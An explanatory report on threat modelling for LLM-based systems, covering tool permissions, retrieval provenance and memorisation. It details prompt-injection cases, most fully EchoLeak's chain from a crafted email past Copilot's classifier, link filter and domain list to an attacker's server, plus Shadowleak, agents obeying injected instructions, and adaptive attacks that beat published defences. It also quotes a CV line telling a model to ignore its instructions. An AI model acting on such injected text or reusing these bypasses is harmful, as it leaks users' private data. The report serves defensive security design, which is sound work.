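# Threat modelling to set requirements for tool permissions, retrieval provenance and memorisation in AI systems

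## What a threat model is and how it leads to a requirement

A threat model is a structured account of what a system holds that needs protection, who might attack it, what they can do, and how they could cause harm. Engineers usually draw one up while they are still designing the system, when changes are easy to make. Security teams have done this for ordinary software for at least two decades, and they now do it for systems built around large language models (LLMs), which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The most useful product of a threat model is a set of requirements, which state what the system must or must not do in terms that someone can check.

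Suppose a town library puts its catalogue online. A visitor types a title into a search box, a web application turns the title into a database query, and the database returns the matching books. The same database holds members' names, addresses and borrowing histories. Those records are an asset, meaning something of value that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* also counts intangible things as assets, such as customer trust and system availability, so the library's assets include its members' trust and the availability of the catalogue.

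An attacker's capabilities matter more than their motive. A stranger on the internet can type anything into the search box and do little else, while a librarian can log in. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) defines a capability as a specific degree of control or visibility over a specific asset, and describes attacks as chains of capabilities. For example, a thief who wants encrypted personal data must be able to read both the encrypted file and the key. A defence that removes one capability therefore blocks that attack, though the analyst still has to look for ways round the defence.

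Paths tend to cross trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The library has one between the public internet and its web application, and another between the application and the database. Analysts mark these boundaries on a data flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores involved, with arrows for the data moving between them. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to validate or block the data they carry.

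Likelihood and impact then determine which threats get attention. The attacker's capability affects likelihood. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on LLM-based systems, gives wasting a model's paid capacity a higher severity score when the attacker needs no privileges than when the attacker needs high ones. The traditional method multiplies likelihood by impact. Microsoft, in a post on risk in AI systems, rejects that method for services at massive scale. A fault that occurs once in a million interactions turns up about every five and a half years in a system that handles 500 a day, but 2,000 times a day in one that handles two billion. Microsoft instead proposes setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

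### STRIDE and LINDDUN

Most analysts use an aid to find threats. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* presented to developers in 2006. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data or code without authority), repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each breaks a property that a secure system should have. For example, tampering breaks integrity, and information disclosure breaks confidentiality. The analyst goes through the diagram element by element and considers which of the six could happen there. This helps newcomers avoid overlooking a whole class of attack, but Microsoft cautions that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented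 Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which STRIDE was fairly slow and missed real threats.

LINDDUN is a method for identifying privacy threats, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* (2018), by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, describes it as inspired by STRIDE, which covers security threats. Its seven threats are linking (connecting separate facts about a person), identifying, non-repudiation, detecting (learning that a record exists without reading it), data disclosure, unawareness (people do not know what happens to their data) and non-compliance with law or policy. Non-repudiation is a goal in security but a threat in LINDDUN, because a person may need to be able to deny having made a search. Detecting is easy to overlook, as in the example from Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*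 of a login page that greets any known email address with "welcome back" and so reveals who has an account. In a worked example on genomic data, the US standards institute NIST examined the workflow one flow at a time. For the handover of a biological sample to a laboratory technician, NIST's *Question 2* dismisses six of the seven threats and keeps linking, because if the technician is known to work on one disease, the sample can be linked to that disease.

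### Seven steps from threat to requirement

Developers need to turn a list of threats into requirements before they know what to build. The seven steps below show how, using the example of the library and the threat of SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the attack is possible when an application inserts a visitor's text directly into a query.

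| Step | What it settles | The library's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection | Members' names, addresses and borrowing histories |
| Attacker | Who, with which capabilities | Anyone on the internet, without an account, who can type any text into the search box |
| Path | How the attacker reaches the asset | The application pastes the text into a query, so SQL commands in the text run as commands |
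| Control objective | What must hold for the path to close | A visitor's text never runs as a command, and the public site cannot reach member records |
| Requirement | A statement someone can check | All queries use parameters; the site's database account can read the catalogue table only |
| Test | How someone checks it | A code scan finds no query that joins strings; an attempt to read member records with the site's account fails |
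| Residual risk | What remains, and who accepts it | A flaw in the database software, or a stolen administrator's password; the head of the library accepts both in writing |

The control objective and the requirement are easy to confuse. The objective describes a state of affairs without specifying how to achieve it, while the requirement commits the developer to a particular means that a tester can check for. The distinction matters later, when the developer proposes a different means and someone has to judge whether it still meets the objective.

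The requirement includes two defences, a parameterised query and a restricted account. With a parameterised query, the application sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value. The restricted account follows the principle of least privilege, which is that each component gets only the access its task needs. If a developer forgets to use parameters somewhere, the account still cannot read the members' table. Microsoft's design advice is likewise to assume that other layers of defence will fail.

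### When instructions and data share one input

Now suppose the library adds an assistant, an LLM that reads members' emails and drafts replies. The developer writes some instructions, the program appends the email, and the model receives both as one sequence of text. A prompt injection is text, often in a document or web page, that a model wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it will later process.

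SQL injection can be prevented because a database engine handles commands and values differently. An LLM enforces no such separation, since it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is less pessimistic. It points to training methods and input formats that try to restore the separation, but calls the result in current systems fragile and hard to validate. On either view, anyone writing requirements cannot rely on the separation, because nobody can verify it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, finds that the defences partly reduce the risk. It also reports a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which roughly one in four injections succeeded against a GPT-4 agent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is a poor guide to current models.

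STRIDE fits this attack awkwardly. The malicious email arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, so nobody has tampered with it on the way, and the sender may not have lied about who they are. The diagram shows only an arrow marked "email text". The boundary that matters runs through the model's input, where the diagram cannot show it. An analyst can still classify the attack. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, files it under tampering, at the component that assembles the prompt. But the analyst has to know beforehand that text can act as a command, and the label may suggest the wrong remedy. Digital signatures are a common defence against tampering, but a signature on a malicious email would still verify.

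LINDDUN has a related difficulty, because an analysis like NIST's works through data flows that the designers listed in advance. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send a borrowing history to an outside address, it creates a flow that was not on the list. A separate gap concerns the model itself. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) argues that LINDDUN does not cover attacks that extract private data from a trained model, which slightly overstates the gap. The paper's own tool classifies one such attack, the reconstruction of facial traits, under disclosure, and working out whether a person's record was in the training data looks a lot like detecting. As with STRIDE, the categories have room for the new attacks but would not prompt an analyst to think of them.

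Practitioners mostly fill the gap by adding catalogues of AI attacks to the older methods. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on an analysis of a healthcare assistant that combined STRIDE with two such catalogues and placed threats at eight boundaries. It is less clear how well the adapted methods work. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to one company's system for turning customers' emails into market reports. The methods found different threats and offered little support for risks from suppliers and human behaviour. Evidence from a single system is limited, but it suggests that a team should not treat any one method's output as complete.

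### Tool calls, retrieval and fine-tuning

A tool call lets a model act. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. One function might renew a library loan, given a member number and a book. The model selects a function by writing its name and arguments as text. Ordinary code, not the model, then reads that text, runs the function with whatever credentials the developer has given the code, and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a model that runs in this loop until it has finished a task.

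The main threat here is misused authority. In security engineering, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and tells designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can do whatever the tools can do. A tool permission is a rule on which functions the model may call, with which arguments, on whose behalf and under what conditions. The natural place for it is therefore the code between the model's output and the function. He passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the library example, an assistant reading a stranger's email could look up opening hours, which the stranger could do anyway, but could not look up a member.

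Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents it did not learn from. A program splits the collection into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meaning. When a question arrives, the program converts it into an embedding too, finds the *k* passages with the closest embeddings, and pastes them into the prompt. Savaliya and colleagues use RAG in their tool, with *k* set to 7.

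This basic procedure measures only similarity of meaning, not who wrote a passage or who could have changed it since. Someone who can add a page to the collection can therefore word it to match a likely question and include a false answer or an injected instruction, without any access to the model. This risk is a reason to set requirements on provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who could alter it and what anyone did to it. The collection also needs protection against disclosure. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that it may hold confidential data, so a retrieval system that ignores the asker's access rights can give one member's file to another.

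When a developer fine-tunes a model, they change the model itself by training it further on a smaller, often private, dataset. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of a record. The training program measures the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise that probability. Many passes over the same few records can push it very high.

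At that point the model may have memorised the record, so that someone who types the beginning gets the rest. Recovering training text through queries is called extraction. A weaker attack, membership inference, only reveals whether a given record was in the training data, which can be damaging if the dataset is a list of debtors. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a training set, unlike a RAG collection, is not deployed with the model, but memorisation leaves some of it encoded in the model. Leaked training records are harder to contain than leaked documents. A retrieval system can check who is asking before it fetches a file, and an administrator can delete the file, but the weights contain no access list, and removing one record's influence usually means training again without it.

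### Three forms a requirement can take

Some requirements are structural rules that prevent the system from doing something, such as "The assistant's account cannot read the members' table". A tester can check such a rule by inspecting the configuration and confirming that the forbidden action fails. Because ordinary code enforces the rule, it holds whatever text reaches the model. This is why David C wants designers to put more weight on safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. These rules also block some useful actions. For example, an assistant that cannot email strangers cannot send them helpful replies.

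Code outside the model has less control over what the model does with text it legitimately holds, so the best available requirement is often a measured threshold, such as "X happens less often than *p*". For example, a threshold could limit how often a fine-tuned model recites its training records. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean attempts support a claim of "below 1 per cent". But an attacker who succeeds 1 per cent of the time and can make 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. To be usable, a threshold must therefore be stated with the test set and the number of attempts behind it, and the system needs some limit on how often an attacker can try.

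Other requirements are process duties, which require someone to assess something. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* contains several, including a duty for teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design. An auditor can confirm that a review took place and who signed it, but this doesn't show whether its conclusion was right. Process duties are the weakest form of requirement as protection, but the only form that suits questions of judgement, such as whether a residual risk is tolerable or whether the feature should exist at all. Microsoft holds that a feature should be rethought if nobody can defend it without unacceptable harm to the people it affects.

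The wording of a requirement does not always show which form it takes. "The assistant must not disclose members' data" reads like a structural rule, but if it is enforced only by a sentence in the model's instructions, it is a threshold that nobody has measured.

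## The Microsoft 365 Copilot data leak and limits on combining capabilities

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's own emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot had several safeguards against this kind of attack, but the researchers bypassed all of them.

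The attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input, as Ravia explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). The input included the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files or Teams messages. Copilot only reads what the employee is allowed to read and only fetches what seems relevant to the question, so the input did not include everything the organisation held.

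Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both rated the attack as needing no account and no action from the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June.

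Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure. Customers would have had trouble checking this themselves, because Copilot's on-screen answer gave no sign that data had been stolen.

### From a stranger's email to a stranger's server

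*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, assumes an attacker who has no access to Copilot and can only send email, and a victim who uses Copilot for ordinary work. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't need to open the email or follow a link, though the victim does have to ask Copilot something.

The email first had to pass a classifier, a separate model that Microsoft used to recognise prompt injections. Ravia's team worded the instructions as though they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier did not block them. Copilot then had to retrieve the email in response to a later question. The team assumed that retrieval works by similarity of meaning, so they wrote one long email with sections on many common workplace subjects. A question about any of these subjects was then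 likely to retrieve part of the email. The model received the malicious text alongside internal documents and followed its instructions.

Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attack used an image to get the data out. The model wrote an answer that contained the image's web address, with the stolen data as part of the address. Browsers load images automatically, and the request for the image would carry the data to the attacker. Microsoft had a filter that removed external links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore sent the request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

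The path therefore crossed four trust boundaries.

| Boundary | Safeguard that failed | Requirement that would have broken the path | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet to mailbox | Injection classifier | None, short of refusing outside email | The organisation could not correspond with anyone |
| Mailbox to model's input | None reported | Copilot answers from internal sources only, unless the user asks for outside email | Answers miss relevant messages from customers and suppliers |
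| Model's output to chat window | Link filter | The window shows links and images from approved addresses only, however the model writes them | Answers contain few outside links or pictures |
| Browser to network | List of permitted domains | No service on the list will fetch an address that the requester supplies | Someone must review every listed service, and some link previews may stop working |

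Reddy and Gujral favour the rule on outside email and write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under it. Yet in their table of countermeasures, they mark the same rule as failing against zero-click theft. The rule's exception may explain the difference, since a user who asks for outside email lets the malicious text back in. They suggest preventing this by never mixing outside and internal sources in one answer. They ran no experiments, so the table's ratings are predictions.

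The requirements for the chat window and the network are similar to protections Microsoft already had, but they differ in the details. Microsoft's filter removed only links written in forms its developers had anticipated. A window that shows only approved addresses doesn't require developers to anticipate every form, and a tester can check it by trying every way of writing a link that the text format allows. The list of permitted domains had a different fault, which was that it included a service Microsoft trusted but that would pass data on to anyone.

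### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", draws on attacks like this one to warn against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver instructions, the private data to have something worth stealing, and the external communication to send it out. If a designer removes any one of these, the theft fails even if the model follows the malicious instructions in full.

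Willison lists 14 earlier cases in other products or features, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The list counts against Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first prompt injection to take data from a working AI product. Ravia claims only that EchoLeak was the first in a widely used product to need no particular behaviour from the victim and to put no restriction on the data taken, which is easier to defend.

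According to Willison, vendors usually fixed these flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is often the quickest repair, but a large product may have many such routes. Before Ravia's team found the one through the Teams service, they had found another through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, that worked if the victim accepted an invitation.

Data can also leave by a route the customer can't see. In an attack called Shadowleak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent found sensitive data in the inbox and sent it to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from its own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers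 and computers might have seen nothing. A requirement to monitor outgoing traffic therefore has to cover the servers where the agent runs.

Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting models to tools, and it encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. One tool may be harmless until the user adds another. Sometimes a single connection completes the trifecta, as in Willison's example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments that an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

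### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta only concerns theft. An agent that reads a malicious web page and then deletes its user's files has leaked nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. It allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
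- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A session lasts as long as the model works from the same accumulated input. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a human who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation". The rule is meant to apply only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

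Meta applies the rule to several invented agents, including a research assistant that browses the web. The assistant must read pages by strangers (A) and fill in forms on arbitrary sites (C), so the developer restricts B by running the browser in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without the user's logged-in accounts. An attacker might still take over the agent through a malicious page but would find little to steal beyond the user's request, which could be sensitive if it concerns, say, an illness or an unannounced merger.

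Another agent writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. It has B and C, so the developer restricts A by checking who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it. This works only if the authorship records are reliable. If an employee pastes text from a public forum into an internal document and the record names the employee as author, the check will let a stranger's text through.

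Email-Bot needs all three properties. It reads messages from anyone, has access to the user's inbox and sends replies. Meta suggests three ways to restrict it. The bot could read only messages from trusted senders, which would stop it from summarising the rest. It could work without real data, which would be fine for testing but would make it useless to customers. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a human has checked the draft.

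Restricting the assistant's ability to send messages suits a working assistant best, but a list of trusted recipients would not prevent every harm. Meta mentions a hijacked bot that sends phishing messages to the user's friends, who would be on any such list. A stricter requirement, based on human checks, might read: "The send function blocks every message unless the user has approved its final text and recipient." This rule is structural, so a tester can call the function directly without an approval and confirm that the message is blocked.

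Copilot had all three properties before the fix, although a list of its tools would not have shown this. It read outside email and internal files, and it could communicate externally only through the images in its answers. A developer applying the rule therefore has to examine both the functions the model can call and how other software handles its output.

An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access, then switches permanently to internal systems with external communication disabled. Any malicious text from the internet is still in the model's input after the switch, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads. The same logic suggests that notes the agent saves for a later session should count as untrusted, because they could reintroduce the malicious text when external communication is enabled again.

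### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Limits on capabilities would be unnecessary if models could resist malicious instructions, and developers have published many defences that appeared to achieve this. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but they had usually tested them with a fixed set of known attacks or with automated attacks not designed for the specific defence.

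Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. An automated attacker repeatedly writes a malicious text, scores the defended system's response and uses the score to improve the text. The study used three automated methods, chosen to suit each defence, and gave them ample computing power. It also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defended systems by hand.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
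|---|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's task or forbid harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate models that detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

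Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than the fixed tests. In one benchmark, for example, MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent of the standard attacks and 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

These figures do not estimate how often an ordinary malicious email would succeed, because the attackers could try repeatedly and see the results. In the tests of detectors, they also saw the detector's confidence score. A stranger who sends one email to a company has much less information. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them, and two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address users who try to make a model misbehave. Even so, the study is strong evidence against relying on a low attack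 success rate from a fixed test. A requirement that depends on the model resisting attacks needs to be tested by someone who knows the defence and has time to work around it.

Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Willison is more critical of commercial products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker who sends many emails is likely to get one through. The EchoLeak classifier illustrates both views, since it missed the attacker's email but might well have caught a clumsier one.

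### Objections to the Rule of Two

Many people want agents because they combine all three properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that agents in businesses often already have all three. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose.

Developers can often reduce the loss of usefulness by splitting the work between sessions. For example, one session could read a stranger's email, with no access to anything else, and produce only a proposed date and time. Another session, with access to the user's calendar but not the email, could then use that date and time. CaMeL, a system that ties each tool permission to the origin of the data involved, is designed to recover more of the lost usefulness. Where neither approach works, the developer has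 to add supervision or document the remaining risk and accept it.

Willison raised a different objection in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). He calls the rule the best practical advice available, but Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that do not matter to its user's security, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

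Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but the rule then depends mostly on B. Almost any useful change affects a system that someone cares about, so most agents that can make such changes have B as well as C. The developer must then decide which systems count as sensitive, and the rule gives little help with that. The rule also leaves out harm that occurs when a person acts on an agent's output. Suppose an assistant with only A and B reads a forged invoice and tells an accountant that a supplier has new bank details. The assistant has sent nothing, but the accountant may pay the wrong account. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers or an agent's own mistakes.

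Human approval is probably the weakest part of the rule. Meta gives the example of a user "blindly confirming" a warning. A user who approves fifty harmless actions a day has little reason to read the next one. Willison, writing about OpenAI's Atlas browser, calls it unfair to leave security decisions to users at all.

Meta replies that developers should not rely on any single layer of defence, and should also follow older principles such as least privilege. This suggests asking users for approval rarely, and only for actions that would do serious harm. The request should also show exactly what will leave the system and where it will go. In EchoLeak, an approval prompt worded "display this answer?" would have been useless, but one showing an unfamiliar web address that contained a company secret might have worked.

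Meta is also researching whether a second AI system could give the approval instead of a human. Approval would then no longer depend on a tired person, but a supervising model that reads the malicious text could also be manipulated by it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every detector they tested, even when they combined several. Until such a supervisor withstands adaptive attacks, it seems unlikely to count as the "reliable means of validation" that Meta's rule requires.

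## CaMeL and later systems that tie tool permissions to the origin of data

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), an agent design that labels every piece of data with its origin. Ordinary code checks the labels before a tool may use the data. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the developer either removes a whole capability from an agent or supervises the agent. CaMeL instead lets an agent read untrusted text, hold private data and send messages, but restricts which data can reach which tool.

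CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the pattern divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and files, and has no tools. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output and refers to it only by a label, so it can tell the program to display "email summary 1" without reading the summary. Instructions in a malicious email therefore never reach the model that can call tools.

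The CaMeL paper describes a gap in this pattern that was new to Willison. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a hidden line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then uses the correct tool and the correct document, but sends the document to the attacker.

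### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "send the notes to the person named in them". The privileged model receives this sentence and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address of the person named here", notes)
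send_email(recipient=address, attachment=notes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. When it fetches the notes, it attaches two labels, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls Sources and Readers. Sources records where a value came from, and Readers records who may see it. In this example, an outside contractor can edit the file, and the user's colleagues Priya and Tom can read it.

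The second line passes the notes to the quarantined model, which must return only an email address. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so the address inherits their sources and counts as untrusted too.

Before the third line runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For example, the developer could write a policy that allows an email only if the recipient already has permission to read its contents, or one that asks the user for approval whenever the address came from a source that outsiders can edit.

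| What the notes contain | Address the quarantined model returns | Recipient must be a permitted reader | Untrusted address needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's name, as their author intended | Priya's | Sends | Asks the user |
| A hidden instruction to use an outside address | The attacker's | Blocks | Asks the user |
| A false line that names Tom instead | Tom's | Sends to Tom | Asks the user |

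The first policy prevents theft without interrupting anyone, but it lets the contractor redirect the notes to Tom. That does little harm here because Tom could read them anyway, but it would be a poor policy for payments. The second policy catches the false line if the user notices the wrong name, but the user must also answer a question about every honest request.

### The threat model and the guarantee

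CaMeL's threat model treats the user's request, the system's own instructions and the output of some tools as trusted. The output of every other tool may contain any text an attacker writes. If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted and offers no protection against it.

Under these assumptions, CaMeL provides control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining an agent's tool calls to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which way the program goes at a branch, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", but it cannot add a branch or a tool call that the privileged model did not write.

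The other part of the guarantee is that the interpreter applies the developer's policies to every tool call. CaMeL's protection is therefore a structural rule, which a tester can check without inventing clever attacks. The tester can replace the quarantined model with a program that always returns the worst value its format allows, such as the attacker's address, and confirm that every forbidden call fails. The guarantee does not ensure that values are true or prevent harmful actions that the policies allow.

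### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent works in simulated accounts that contain an attacker's text. It has four environments, each with its own user tasks and attacker's goals. The office environment, with email, a calendar and files, has 40 tasks and 6 goals. The Slack workplace has 21 tasks and 5 goals, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. In the bank, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants money sent to another account.

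After each run, ordinary code checks the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The designers did not use an LLM as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. The benchmark reports three rates: tasks solved with no attack, tasks solved correctly under attack, and attacks that succeed.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times with each model. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which labels data in a similar way.

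| System | Model | Tasks solved, no attack | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |

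With its policies switched on, CaMeL failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The policies also stopped the few attacks that had succeeded without them. The benchmark understates how useful the policies are. In 97 of its 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. Separating the two models generally stops these attacks, with or without the policies. The policies matter in the other 47, such as when the user asks to pay a bill and the attacker changes the payee. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed texts, and the study of twelve defences showed that attackers achieve much more when they adapt to the target.

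These figures are rough. With 16 tasks, the 95 per cent interval around CaMeL's 38 per cent extends about 27 points either way, and the table leaves out the many attacked CaMeL runs that did not finish. Garby and colleagues developed Randori, so they also have an interest in the comparison. However, they cite a similar result from another group, in which CaMeL solved 7 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on.

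Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested agents without CaMeL, which neither setting does, using an extended AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately with no policies configured.

CaMeL can also waste work because it checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call. An agent may spend a long time analysing a security alert before the interpreter blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with a tool that examines the whole program before it runs. The tool can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring the response team's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the tool sends the privileged model the offending path and prompts it for another plan. The method may reject some safe programs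 because it considers every possible number of loop iterations.

### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving actions. Willison shares both worries. He has worked in application security for two decades and admits he still hasn't mastered Amazon's cloud permission system, so he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about policies.

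The banking results show that a strict policy can block legitimate tasks. If no payment may use details from an untrusted file, the agent can't pay a bill that arrives as a file. Randori handles this through endorsement, which lets the planning model declare, before it has seen any outside data, that a particular untrusted value can be used as if it were trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, the number of tasks solved with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. But endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

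No label could have distinguished that attack from the user's wish, because the user had told the agent to follow the file. One of the two attacks that succeeded in the CaMeL paper's tests was of this kind, and the paper places it outside its threat model. A developer has to decide who accepts the risk. A bank might accept endorsement for bills below a certain amount and require a person to check the payee on larger ones.

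### False text within a valid plan

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so it must plan in advance for everything that might appear there. CaMeL plans average about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The plans for computer use had about 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan went unused in any one run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted agents retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

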